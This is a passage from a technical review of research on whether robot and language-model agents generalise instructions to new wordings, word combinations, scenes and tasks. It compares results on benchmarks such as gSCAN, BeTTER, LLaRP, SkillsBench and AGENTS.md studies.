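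This is good evidence that an agent can learn to tell apart new combinations of colour and shape from what it sees and the rewards it gets. It is much weaker evidence that the agent understands new phrases. An agent has to use the instruction to choose its first object, but the comparison excludes every attempt in which that choice was wrong. After a correct first choice, either agent can look for more objects of the same kind. In the lifting test, by contrast, the agent can't tell from the room whether to lift an object or look at it, so it has to get that from the words.

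Hill and colleagues don't claim that their agent is fully systematic, and they have no theory of why it generalises as well as it does. They also accept that someone could describe their results as interpolation between training examples.

### SCAN with objects

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which pairs commands like SCAN's with a grid containing circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The network receives the command and a symbolic description of the grid, and must produce the whole sequence of actions. It learns by imitation from more than 300,000 examples.

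The right actions now depend on the scene. "The small circle" can refer to a circle of any size except the largest, depending on what else is in the grid. Objects of the two larger sizes count as heavy, so the agent has to push them twice to move them one square. Adverbs change the whole route. For example, walking "cautiously" means looking both ways before every step.

Ruis and colleagues tested a recurrent network with an image encoder. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) later tested a transformer with attention in both directions between the words and the grid. The table shows how often each model produced exactly the right sequence.

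| What the test requires | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar commands in new grids | 97.7% | 99.95% |
| Yellow squares, which training commands never called "yellow" | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Red squares, which were never the target in training | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| Circles of size 2 as "small", after training only on grids where they weren't the small ones | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a heavy square, after only pulling it | 92.5% | 99.98% |
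| Walking to the south-west, after training on all other directions | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", after a single example | 0% | 0% |
| Pulling "while spinning", after training on each separately | 22.7% | 22.2% |

The recurrent network mostly failed to find the right object. On commands containing "the red square", it succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 17% for picking an object at random. It had learned about red circles and blue squares without learning to combine "red" with "square". On commands containing "small", it seemed to pick at random between the two circles of the right colour.

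The transformer solved all of these, so they don't show a general limit of neural networks. Its advantage came from the connections between the words and the grid. When Qiu and colleagues removed those connections, its score on red squares fell to 32%, while its score on familiar commands stayed at 97%. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) reports that even simple transformers do well on gSCAN after small changes to their design or training data.

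On the last three tests, Qiu and colleagues also checked where the agent ended up. In the "cautiously" test, it reached the right square 98% of the time but never produced the right sequence of actions. When pulling while spinning, it reached the right square 88% of the time. So it usually chose the right object but failed to complete the task, although its training had included about 66,000 examples of spinning and 69,000 of pulling. In the south-west test, it got to the right row or column 78% of the time but never both. Ruis and colleagues had seen the same with their network, whose attention was on the right square even though it didn't produce the actions to get there.

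Qiu and colleagues then made finding the object harder, with commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle". The transformer scored 95% on familiar kinds of command, but 50% when yellow squares were the target for the first time. It scored 59% when the target was directly north of the other object, a relation left out of training. The connections between words and grid had solved the original tests, but removing them raised this score to 86%. No version of the model was best on every test.

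The transformer also needed a lot of data. On most of the tests, its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the original examples (roughly 144,000), even though the language has at most a few dozen words.

### When "red" means "down"

VLAs start with much more knowledge of words than these small networks. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests whether they can use that knowledge after fine-tuning. It introduces a simulated benchmark called BeTTER, in which the policies have already practised all the necessary movements, so poor motor control is unlikely to explain any failures.

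In one task, a robot must pick up one of two objects, which the instruction identifies either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). When the instruction used colour, the red object was at the bottom during training but at the top in the test. The table shows how often each policy grasped the correct object. A policy that always grasped one of the two at random would score 50%.

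| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 had apparently learned an instruction shortcut in which "red" means moving down. This kind of shortcut also explains the perfect scores on "top" and "bottom", because a memorised upward movement is the right response to "top" in any layout. These scores are therefore no evidence that the policy understands position words any better than colour words.

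Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, which happened to be right for "top" and "red". π0.5 often stopped moving. The researchers suggest that the word "red" pulled it down while the sight of the red object pulled it up, and that the two cancelled out, but they didn't test this. All the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per instruction. That is enough to establish GR00T-N1.6's pattern, but π0.5's scores are hard to tell from guessing with so few attempts.

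### Two familiar steps in a new order

BeTTER also tests new combinations of whole steps. The policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. In the test, they had to pack fries and then a drink.

| Policy | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

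The policies tended to reach for the burger first, as in every training example. But they also often failed on the sequences they were trained on, so ordinary mistakes must explain some of their failures on the new sequence.

A rough calculation shows how many to expect. Suppose each step succeeds or fails independently, and let a, b and c be the success rates for packing the burger, fries and drink. For π0.5, ab = 0.60 and ac = 0.45. Multiplying the two and dividing by a² gives

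bc = (0.60 × 0.45) / a² ≥ 0.27

since a can't be more than 1. If π0.5 could freely combine the steps it knows, it should therefore have succeeded at least 27% of the time, not 5%. The corresponding figures are 30% for GR00T-N1.6, which scored 15%, and 26% for Being-H0.5, which scored 0%. The policies did worse than their skills allow, although with so few attempts, GR00T-N1.6's shortfall could be due to chance.

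A related test shows that the policies used the number of burgers in view to decide on the next step. Every training scene began with two burgers, and the operator packed one of them first, so a single burger always meant that it was time for the fries. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went straight to the fries.

### New wordings and new behaviours

Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, tested their agent, LLaRP, separately on new wordings and new behaviours. LLaRP tidies simulated houses. It is built on LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning trains only the parts that feed camera images into the model and turn its output into actions. The researchers trained LLaRP on 150,000 instructions, then tested it on 1,000 new ones in houses it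 hadn't seen.

At each step, LLaRP chooses one of 70 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the sink, rather than controlling an arm directly. The simulator carries out the skill immediately. The table compares LLaRP with two other systems. One is a similar network with the same pretrained image encoder but no pretrained language model. The other is ChatGPT, which had no training on the tasks and received no images, only written feedback about where it was and what had failed.

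| Test | Example or description | LLaRP | Without language pretraining | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | "In the fridge, stow an apple" | 92% | 59% | 58% |
| New wording | "The round red fruit" instead of "apple" | 26% | 3% | 24% |
| New wording | A situation that implies the object, such as wanting a healthy snack | 34% | 4% | 10% |
| New wording | An irrelevant remark before the request | 32% | 13% | 11% |
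| New wording | A place described by what it is next to | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| New behaviour | An object that is new to this type of request | 95% | 58% | 61% |
| New behaviour | Moving three objects, after at most two in training | 47% | 15% | 24% |
| New behaviour | "If the fridge is open…" | 39% | 1% | 5% |
| New behaviour | "Put all the apples in the fridge" | 0% | 0% | 2% |

On average, LLaRP scored 38% on new wordings and 45% on new behaviours. These averages depend on which tests Szot and colleagues included, and individual scores range from 0% to 95%, so the higher average doesn't mean that new behaviours are easier.

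The 95% for new objects is less impressive than it looks. Szot and colleagues held these objects out of instructions that ask for a single object to be moved. LLaRP had presumably handled them in other training instructions, since otherwise it could not have learned which of its 70 outputs picks up an orange. So, like Hill and colleagues' lifting test, this one shows that an agent can use a familiar object in an unfamiliar type of request.

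The 39% on conditional instructions is also weak evidence. The fridge was open in half of these tests, so an agent that ignored the condition and always did the same thing could succeed up to half the time. The 0% on "all" is more informative. LLaMA's training text certainly contains many correct uses of "all", but LLaRP's training instructions always made clear how many objects to move, and LLaRP never learned to keep searching for more.

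Pretraining on text helped a great deal. The network without it scored 90% on the training instructions but only 17% on the new ones, compared with 99% and 42% for LLaRP. However, that network had 2 billion parameters and LLaRP had 7 billion, so size may explain part of the gap.

Some of these tests depend little on sight. Without any images, ChatGPT succeeded about 60% of the time on rephrased requests and new objects. Trying to pick up an apple that isn't there only uses up a step, so an agent can go from place to place and keep trying. When Szot and colleagues made such mistakes end the attempt, and also required the agent to signal when it had finished, LLaRP's overall score on new instructions fell from 42% to 28%. Its score on the training instructions fell even further, from 99% to 56%, which means much of the difficulty was in acting correctly rather than in understanding new requests.

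### Robots trained on many tasks

The most relevant recent results for real robots come from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with about 5 billion parameters on data from many robots, homes and tasks, along with videos of people and material from the web. They then tested it without further training on the test tasks.

π0.7 receives more than a short instruction. Its input can include a description of the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generating model makes this picture from the current camera view and the description. It therefore does some of the work of linking words to objects, and π0.7 can act on the picture.

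Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. The rooms were new, but it is less clear how new the instructions were. Ai and colleagues say the size and variety of their training data make this hard to measure.

They therefore designed some requests to be unusual, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 did better on these than the earlier models, and better still when it was given the generated pictures. This is evidence that the system as a whole uses language flexibly, though some of that flexibility comes from the image-generating model.

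In π0.7's training data, robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In another test, Ai and colleagues asked the model to do the reverse, and they report that it can follow instructions that go against patterns in its data. This is stronger evidence than success in a new kitchen, where the usual behaviour may well be the right one.

π0.7 can also do tasks that weren't in its training data, such as toasting a bagel or loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. But a person can coach it through such a task one step at a time. The robot then has to carry out each step in an unfamiliar situation, while the person works out which steps the task needs and in what order. Ai and colleagues can use the coaching to train a higher-level policy that gives these step-by-step instructions itself, and the robot then works without help. By that point, though, the system has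 had training on the task.

### Why the results differ

Hill and colleagues' agent, a small network that learned every word from scratch, lifted new objects almost perfectly, while GR00T-N1.6, a large pretrained model, went the wrong way when asked for the red object. This is the sharpest contrast, and size and pretraining can't explain it because both favour GR00T-N1.6.

Differences in the training scenes can probably explain the different results. Hill and colleagues put two objects in random positions, so the agent needed the instruction to choose between them and couldn't link any word to a fixed movement. The gSCAN examples also pair each command with more than 170 different grids. In BeTTER, "red" went with the same movement throughout training, so a policy could succeed by memorising that movement. Chen and colleagues' results with a real robot arm fit this explanation, because the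 arm did far better after training on the same instructions in four layouts instead of one. Repeating BeTTER's colour test after training with the red object in both positions would test the explanation directly.

Agents do best when they apply a familiar routine to a different object, as in lifting a helicopter, pushing a heavy square or putting away an orange. They do much worse when they need a new sequence of actions, as in pulling while spinning, packing the fries first or collecting all the apples. This resembles the difference between sums and chains in text commands. The distinction doesn't explain every failure, because agents also had trouble identifying objects and places by their relation to something else.

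Fine-tuning on a few tasks is another likely cause. The versions of π0.5 that failed on LIBERO and BeTTER had all been fine-tuned on a small set of tasks, whereas Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without further fine-tuning, so the two sets of results are compatible. But narrow fine-tuning can't explain every failure, since Ai and colleagues say that earlier VLAs often struggled even with the instructions they were trained on unless they had such fine-tuning. A general-purpose model with no robot fine-tuning would be a useful comparison, and *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) has begun to evaluate GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy.

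Pretraining helps policies in new surroundings, but a benchmark with familiar scenes can hide this. BeTTER compared three versions of one policy: one without pretraining on robot data, one with it, and one pretrained on a mixture of robot data and general image-and-text data. On LIBERO, where the scenes are familiar, all three scored between 96% and 98%. On CALVIN, which tests policies in an environment they haven't trained in, they completed an average of 3.67, 3.86 and 4.09 out of five tasks in a row, respectively.

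They suggest that VLAs lose much of their knowledge of language because they use small models and low-resolution images. In their tests, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters scored 27.5% at pointing to places described in words, and a version with 2 billion scored 6%. Extra training raised the smaller model's score to 29.5%, but the score fell to 7.5% when the model received a single small image, as a robot policy often does.

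That may be true of some policies, but it doesn't explain GR00T-N1.6's mistake. During fine-tuning, the researchers kept its vision and language parts fixed so that it wouldn't forget what words mean, and trained only the parts that turn their output into movement. Those parts still learned to move down for "red", because that was always where the red object was in training.

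## Reusing language across environments and tasks

GR00T-N1.6 linked "red" to a downward movement, which worked only while the red object stayed at the bottom. In 2022, Li and colleagues worried about agents tying words to their training surroundings in this way. They wanted agents to learn stable, reusable meanings.

A word is stable if it keeps its effect on the agent's behaviour when the environment changes. If S(l, e) is the success rate with instruction l in environment e, stability means

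S(l, e) ≈ S(l, e′) for any two environments in which the request is feasible

What an agent learned for task A is reusable if it helps the agent do a different task B better, or learn it sooner, than an agent that never practised A. As with rewording, an agent can pass this test even if it ignores its instructions.

An agent can reuse language across environments without reusing it across tasks, and vice versa. A robot that uses language as a code might fetch the red ball from any room, yet be unable to use that skill for any other request. A kitchen robot that has learned "cup" as the name of the left-hand shelf can use the word for fetching, washing and filling cups, but it fails at all three tasks if somebody moves the cups.

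### Varying everything except the goal

Li and colleagues' remedy, element randomisation, keeps the instruction and the goal object fixed and varies everything else, so that the goal object is the only thing successful attempts have in common. Robotics researchers were already using domain randomisation, which varies how a simulation looks. Element randomisation also varies the structure of the task. An agent learning to find the exit of a maze would train in many different mazes, rather than in one maze whose wallpaper changes.

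They built their agent in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms that contain balls, boxes, keys and doors. The method has four steps:

1. Train a low-level policy in single rooms of 7 × 7 squares. It receives a partial view of the room and a subgoal, which is one of the 24 one-hot object labels. It earns a reward only for interacting with that object, which stands in a random place among distractors.
2. Train a high-level policy to turn sentences into subgoals. It receives a sentence such as "pick up the red ball" and a count of each kind of object in the room, and picks one of the 24 labels. A vague request such as "open a door" should ideally give every door in the room the same chance.
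3. Put the agent in a new task with several rooms, where it tries out subgoals at random until it reaches the final reward.
4. Translate the successful subgoals into sentences, store them in order, and replay them. If the objects have changed, the agent tries related sentences. After "open the red door", for example, it might try "pick up a red object" or "open a door".

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the agent's expected return, J. In simplified notation,

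J = Σ_ε ρ(I_ε) π(ε | I_ε)

Here ε is a goal object, ρ(I_ε) is how often the instruction for it occurs, and π(ε | I_ε) is the probability that the agent reaches it. If half the instructions ask for a ball that the agent reaches 90% of the time, and half for a door that it reaches 70% of the time, J is 0.8. Li and colleagues conclude that maximising reward in randomised tasks amounts to learning to represent goal objects independently of their surroundings.

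The proof assumes that every instruction names one goal object, that the reward is 1 for interacting with that object and 0 otherwise, and that the agent explores enough. The formula then follows almost by definition, because the average of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of getting the 1. It would also hold for an agent that trains in one unchanging room and memorises a route to the ball. Randomisation helps because a memorised route stops earning rewards when the ball keeps moving, but the formula doesn't express this.

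That is a good argument for stability, but the relabelling argument still applies. Shuffling the 24 labels before training would leave the best possible score unchanged, so an agent can learn a perfectly stable code.

### Longer routes without instructions

Li and colleagues tested the agent in buildings with three, five and nine rooms. The agent had to collect keys and open the right doors on the way to a final object, the only source of reward. Positions were random in every test, and in the hardest test the objects also changed.

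They compared it with their low-level policy alone, without language, and with HIRO and Option-Critic, two earlier methods in which an agent learns how to divide its decisions into high-level and low-level ones. The table shows success rates. The HIRO and Option-Critic results are for versions that first practised in single rooms. Without that practice, both stayed below 1% in every building.

| Building | Subgoals needed | Li and colleagues' agent | HIRO | Option-Critic | Low-level policy alone |
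|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 5 | 79% | 39% | 22% | 19% |
| Five rooms | 9 | 35% | 5% | under 1% | 1% |
| Nine rooms | 13 | 28% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Nine rooms, changing objects | 13 | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The other methods could retrain in the new buildings, while Li and colleagues' agent kept its networks fixed. This gave the other methods less of an advantage than it may seem, because the agent could also adapt by searching each building and storing whatever worked. It also began with 24 ready-made skills that matched the objects in the buildings.

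Those skills greatly shorten the search. Getting through three rooms takes at least 20 movements. Even with only two options per movement, there are about a million possible sequences, while choosing one of six objects five times gives only 7,776. This advantage comes from having subgoals, so numbered subgoals would work as well as named ones.

Success rates seem to fall in the larger buildings mostly because the agent has to use more skills in a row. If each subgoal succeeds independently, 79% success over five subgoals requires 95% reliability on each, and 28% over thirteen requires 91%. The skills therefore seem to have worked about as well in the large buildings as in the small ones, which is decent evidence that the low-level skills are stable and reusable.

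These tests provide hardly any evidence about language, because none of them gave the agent an instruction. The agent found its route by trial and error, and a memory that stored numbers such as "7, 12, 3" would have replayed it as well as one that stored sentences. The words could have helped only in the last test, by suggesting related things to try. The agent succeeded 6% of the time in that test, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and Li and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that picks its substitutes at random.

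Li and colleagues don't show a training curve for the high-level policy, the only part that reads sentences, because they consider its task easier. They also report no test on a held-out combination of colour and shape. The 24 labels would be poorly suited to such a test, since a seventh colour would need four new labels with nothing to connect them to the old shapes. They acknowledge that their fixed set of subgoals can't handle new kinds of object.

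### Sentences between two levels of an agent

An earlier paper, *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019), also splits an agent into two levels, but its low-level policy receives the whole instruction. The policy pushes coloured objects around a simulated table until a description is true, such as a red ball being in front of a blue cube.

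An untrained agent almost never makes the requested description true, so it would rarely earn a reward. Jiang and colleagues therefore relabel failed attempts at one instruction as successful examples of another. They use a program to find a sentence that describes where the objects ended up, then train the policy as if that sentence had been the instruction.

The high-level policy then solves longer tasks by picking an instruction, letting the low-level policy act for five steps, and picking again. The agent reused one low-level policy, without retraining, for three tasks: arranging objects to satisfy ten relations, ordering them by colour, and sorting four of them around a fifth. It earned a reward only when everything was in place. It learned all three tasks, whereas an ordinary single-level agent learned two, and HIRO and Option-Critic learned none.

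To test whether the sentences themselves mattered, Jiang and colleagues trained the low-level policy with other inputs. One was a vector from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a sentence and restore it. Their autoencoder restored every sentence perfectly, so its vectors contained all the information in the sentences, but not in separate words.

The researchers held out either a random 30% of the 600 instructions or every instruction with "red" in its first half. The table shows how many instructions the agent completed in 100 steps.

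| Input | Random split: trained | Random split: held out | "Red" split: trained | "Red" split: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Compressed vector | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Random behaviour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With sentences, the agent lost 60% of its performance when "red" appeared in an unfamiliar position, but it still did far better than random. With compressed vectors, it lost 90%, but it had barely learned its training instructions either, which makes the two losses harder to compare. The experiment shows that sentences were much easier to learn from, and that what the agent learned from them partly carried over to new sentences.

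The agent also trained with one-hot labels, one for each sentence. With few instructions, it did at least as well with labels as with sentences. When Jiang and colleagues reworded the 600 instructions into more than 10,000, the agent did worse with labels and better with sentences.

*DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple task to show why arbitrary labels are hard to learn in large numbers. An agent has to reach one of ten places in a grid, and each instruction is a number assigned to a place at random. The agent learns from 1,024 recorded routes. It usually reached the right place when fewer than 16 numbers were in use, but its success rate dropped sharply as the count rose towards 512, when each number had only two recordings on average. Doubling the size of the network didn't solve the problem. What the agent learns about one number doesn't help it with another, so it has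 to learn each one from its own recordings.

Jiang and colleagues' high-level policy has a weakness of this kind too. It picks sentences from a fixed list of 80 or 240, with a separate output for each, instead of composing them. Shuffling the list before training would make no difference to it. The high-level policy therefore uses each sentence as a code, even though the low-level policy processes it as a combination of words. Jiang and colleagues also tried having the high-level policy generate its own sentences, with promising early results but considerable difficulties.

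### Learning the skills before the words

The low-level policies of Jiang and colleagues need sentences from the start. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020) separates learning to move objects from learning language. Its simulated robot arm first learns to rearrange three coloured blocks without any language. Each goal is a list of nine bits, three for which pairs of blocks are close together and six for which block is above which. The arm can reach 35 of these arrangements.

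A second network then learns to turn a sentence into goals. Given the current arrangement and a sentence such as "get red above green", it generates arrangements that satisfy the sentence. There are 102 sentences. For a given sentence and starting arrangement, an average of 16.7 final arrangements are correct, and the training data contained only 3.4 of them.

Colas and colleagues left some sentences out of training, and 90% of the goals generated for those sentences were still correct, compared with 93% for familiar pairs of sentence and starting arrangement. When both the sentence and the starting arrangement were new, 92% of the goals were correct. The arm carried out 89% of instructions on the first attempt. With up to five attempts it carried out 99%, because it could generate a different goal that fitted the same sentence.

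This design also handles "and", "or" and "not". The program generates the set of goals for each sentence, then takes the overlap, union or complement, respectively. The arm succeeded on 74% of such combinations at the first attempt and 94% within five attempts. Hill and colleagues' agent had much more difficulty with "not", but it had to learn what the word does, whereas the designers of this system supplied the rule and the nine relations the rule operates on.

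### A task language that the agent learns

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, replace the hand-made bits with learned ones. Their system, TALAR, uses five balls in Jiang and colleagues' simulator and 80 tasks, such as moving the red ball to the left of the blue one. It learns in three stages:

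1. A network compares the scene before and after a ball moves and describes the change as a string of bits. Some bits pick out objects and others indicate whether a relation holds, though nobody specifies which objects or relations. The training goal is to make the bits useful for guessing missing words in a human-language description of the change.
2. A translator learns to produce these bits from a sentence alone.
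3. The policy learns by reinforcement to act on the translated bits. The translator stays fixed, so that it can't overfit to the policy.

Pang and colleagues phrased each task in 18 ways and trained on nine of the phrasings. They compared TALAR with a policy that received a one-hot label for each sentence and with two policies that received BERT's encoding of the sentence, either as real numbers or compressed into bits. The last column of the table shows results for training sentences with small mistakes, such as a missing "the".

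| Input to the policy | Training wordings | New wordings | Wordings with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALAR's task language | 99.9% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| One-hot label per sentence | 86.5% | 47.6% | 62.1% |
| BERT, as bits | 64.0% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| BERT, as ordinary numbers | 60.7% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

TALAR scored highest throughout, but it lost over 21 points on new wordings, while BERT with bits lost nothing. TALAR's lead on new wordings comes from learning the tasks better, not from handling the change in wording better. The 47.6% for one-hot labels on new wordings is odd, because a label that never occurred in training should give the policy no information. If many attempts succeed by luck, the other scores on new wordings are inflated too.

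The form of the task language mattered less than the separate training. When Pang and colleagues replaced the objects and relations with plain bits, success on new wordings fell only from 78.3% to 77.1%. With ordinary numbers, success was 78.1%, but that version was less robust to mistakes. All 80 tasks occurred in training, so these scores only measure success on new wordings, not on new combinations.

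### What a middle code keeps and what it loses

In each of these designs except Jiang and colleagues', the low-level policy never receives the sentence. It receives a code c = f(l), so

π(a | o, l) = π(a | o, f(l))

If two sentences have the same code, the agent has to treat them alike. This helps with "grab the red ball" and "pick up the red ball", but it hurts with "pick up the red ball gently" if the code can't represent "gently". The table compares what reaches the low-level policy in each agent.

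| Agent | Input to the low-level policy | Goals in the experiments | Do goals share parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One of 24 object labels | 24 | No |
| Colas and colleagues | Nine bits about the blocks | 35 | Yes, by design |
| Pang and colleagues | A learned string of bits | 80 | Yes, learned |
| Jiang and colleagues | The whole sentence | 600, before rewording | Yes, the words |

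A middle code can therefore make language more stable, by removing differences in wording that don't matter and by letting the agent practise each skill in many surroundings. But it also sets a fixed limit on what anyone can ask for. Language can help with new combinations, and whether the code removes that benefit depends on whether it has parts. Li and colleagues' labels don't record that a red ball and a red box are both red, whereas Colas and colleagues' bits keep the equivalent information about blocks.

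A language made of parts can also help the high-level policy. Pang and colleagues trained two high-level policies to arrange the balls, both using the same low-level policy. One produced strings in the task language, and the other picked sentences by number from a list, as Jiang and colleagues' agent does. The policy that produced task language learned much faster.

### Written skills for language-model agents

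An agent built on a language model can use ordinary text as its middle layer. Companies and users now save instructions for such agents as skills. A skill is a folder with a text file that explains how to do a certain kind of task, and sometimes scripts and examples. The agent opens it when it seems relevant. The text isn't limited to a fixed set of meanings. If it was written after the model's training ended, it can't be a label that training attached to a stored behaviour, though it might still trigger a similar stored behaviour.

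In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by experts in the field. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Each skill had to cover a class of problems rather than give the answer to one, and the task instructions never named the skill to use.

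Some of the gain probably comes from things other than the agents' use of language. Many of the most helpful skills contained working scripts, and running a script takes much less understanding than following a written procedure. Reviewers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. Finally, the study did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

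The content of the skills still mattered. Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with exhaustive documentation gained 0.7. Skills lowered performance on 13 tasks, typically by prescribing a more complicated procedure than the task needed.

Agents were bad at writing their own skills. In the three combinations that Li, Liu and colleagues tested, agents with self-written skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents without skills. Some never opened the files they had written, some spent effort on writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed advice that was stated confidently but wrong. *SkillsBench* used models from the first half of 2026, but newer models have similar trouble. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol rewrote skills for 30 rounds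 without feedback on whether the changes helped. The rewritten skills scored on average 6.0 points below the originals, and it made little difference which of the two models used them.

These tests mostly pair a skill with the kind of task it was written for. *EconSkills* (2026), which tests web agents that look up economic data, comes closer to testing reuse. On 100 held-out variants of familiar tasks, the success rate was 41.0% without help, 49.3% with a matching skill drawn from earlier attempts, and 7.0% with the raw record of one earlier attempt. Agents given the raw record tended to stop too early. The record and the skill also differed in length and layout, so abstraction may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that replaying what worked once, as Li and colleagues' grid-world agent did, is a poor way to handle a variant of the task.

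Reuse across tasks has given smaller and less consistent gains. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compared skills written as text with skills written as program code. When an agent retrieved skills for whole tasks, text lowered success by 1.2 points and code by 4.1. When an agent retrieved them for parts of tasks, text raised success by 1.9 points and code by 0.5. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol controlled a robot with either one skill for the same task or up to three relevant skills, including some from other tasks. The wider choice cut the average time from 39.9 to 35.9 minutes, but success in the first episode fell from 67.5% to 52.5%.

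Other models can read text, which does give it one advantage over an internal code. Riveland and Pouget's second network could use the first network's words but not its internal task vector. *SkillGen* (2026) found that text also transfers between language models, though less reliably. In 120 pairings, it gave skills written by one model to another and compared the second model's score with its score without skills. The skills did no harm in 70% of the pairings and added more than 5 points in 42%. The 70% includes skills that the system had rejected and replaced with ones that do nothing, so it overstates how often skills transfer.

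An agent also has to find the right skill. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a model picked the correct skill 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 or 32, but only 64% of the time from a library of 256. With better search methods, accuracy starts to fall only at larger library sizes. Success with a hand-picked skill therefore shows that an agent can use the text, but not that it will recognise when to use it.

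### Instructions that agents follow without doing better

Programmers write standing instructions for coding agents in files with names like AGENTS.md, which describe a project and its conventions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects that have such a file and 300 from projects that don't. They ran the tasks without a file, with a model-generated one, and, where one existed, with the developers' own.

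Generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but generated files increased costs by 20% or more.

The agents nevertheless followed the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, but Gloaguen and colleagues also found that, on the same tasks, agents used such tools more with the files than without them. With the files, the agents also ran more tests and read more of the code.

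*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale, in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. This is weak evidence that the files don't help, because the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. Its most interesting result is that Claude Code ran one project's full set of tests less often, 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, when given the file's warning that the full set takes over 20 minutes. Khatri noticed this only after the fact and in a handful of tasks, so the result needs to be replicated.

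Language can therefore change an agent's behavior without changing its success rate. An instruction to use uv changes what the agent does, as it should, but the agent may still be unable to fix the bug. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agent lacked programming skill, not information about the project. The reverse happened in LIBERO-Object, where the success rate was high even though the instruction had no effect.

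### Instructions and examples inside a language model

A person can also specify a task by giving examples. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list like "Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago" specify the same task, so a model with one general representation of the task might arrive at it from either. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for this shared representation in models with up to 8 billion parameters, on about 50 simple tasks.

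They used function vectors, a way of extracting a task from a model's internal activity. The researchers recorded the average output of each attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between words, while the model did a task correctly. They then inserted each head's average output into runs with an uninformative prompt to see which heads made the right answer more likely. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads that did this most. To test it, they added the vector to the model's activity in a run with no instruction.

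This worked for instructions as well as for examples. In the best models, the vector from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the models used mostly different heads for the two kinds of prompt. Of the top 20 heads for each kind, only 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

That overlap is small but far greater than chance, since the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average. The shared heads also behaved more alike between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they contain different information. In some cases, though, adding the same vector twice worked as well as adding both.

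Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples don't produce a common task representation that function vectors can detect, though they note that their method can't prove that none exists. Even if none did, that wouldn't mean the model uses instructions as a code. A general representation doesn't require every description of a task to end up in the same place in the network, because a model could respond correctly to new instructions and new examples through two partly separate mechanisms.

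## What would show that an agent's use of language is general

A test of whether an agent's use of language is general has to vary the wording, the combination of words, the scene and the task, and compare the agent's behaviour with what a less capable agent would do.

### What four kinds of agent would do

Suppose a robot has learned to carry out several requests, and "put the red cup on the tray" is the usual one in a particular scene. The table lists the predicted behavior of four kinds of agent after each of seven changes. The agent with a task code responds to an unfamiliar instruction by doing the task it learned for the most similar trained instruction. The agent that ties words to movements resembles GR00T-N1.6, which moved down in response to "red".

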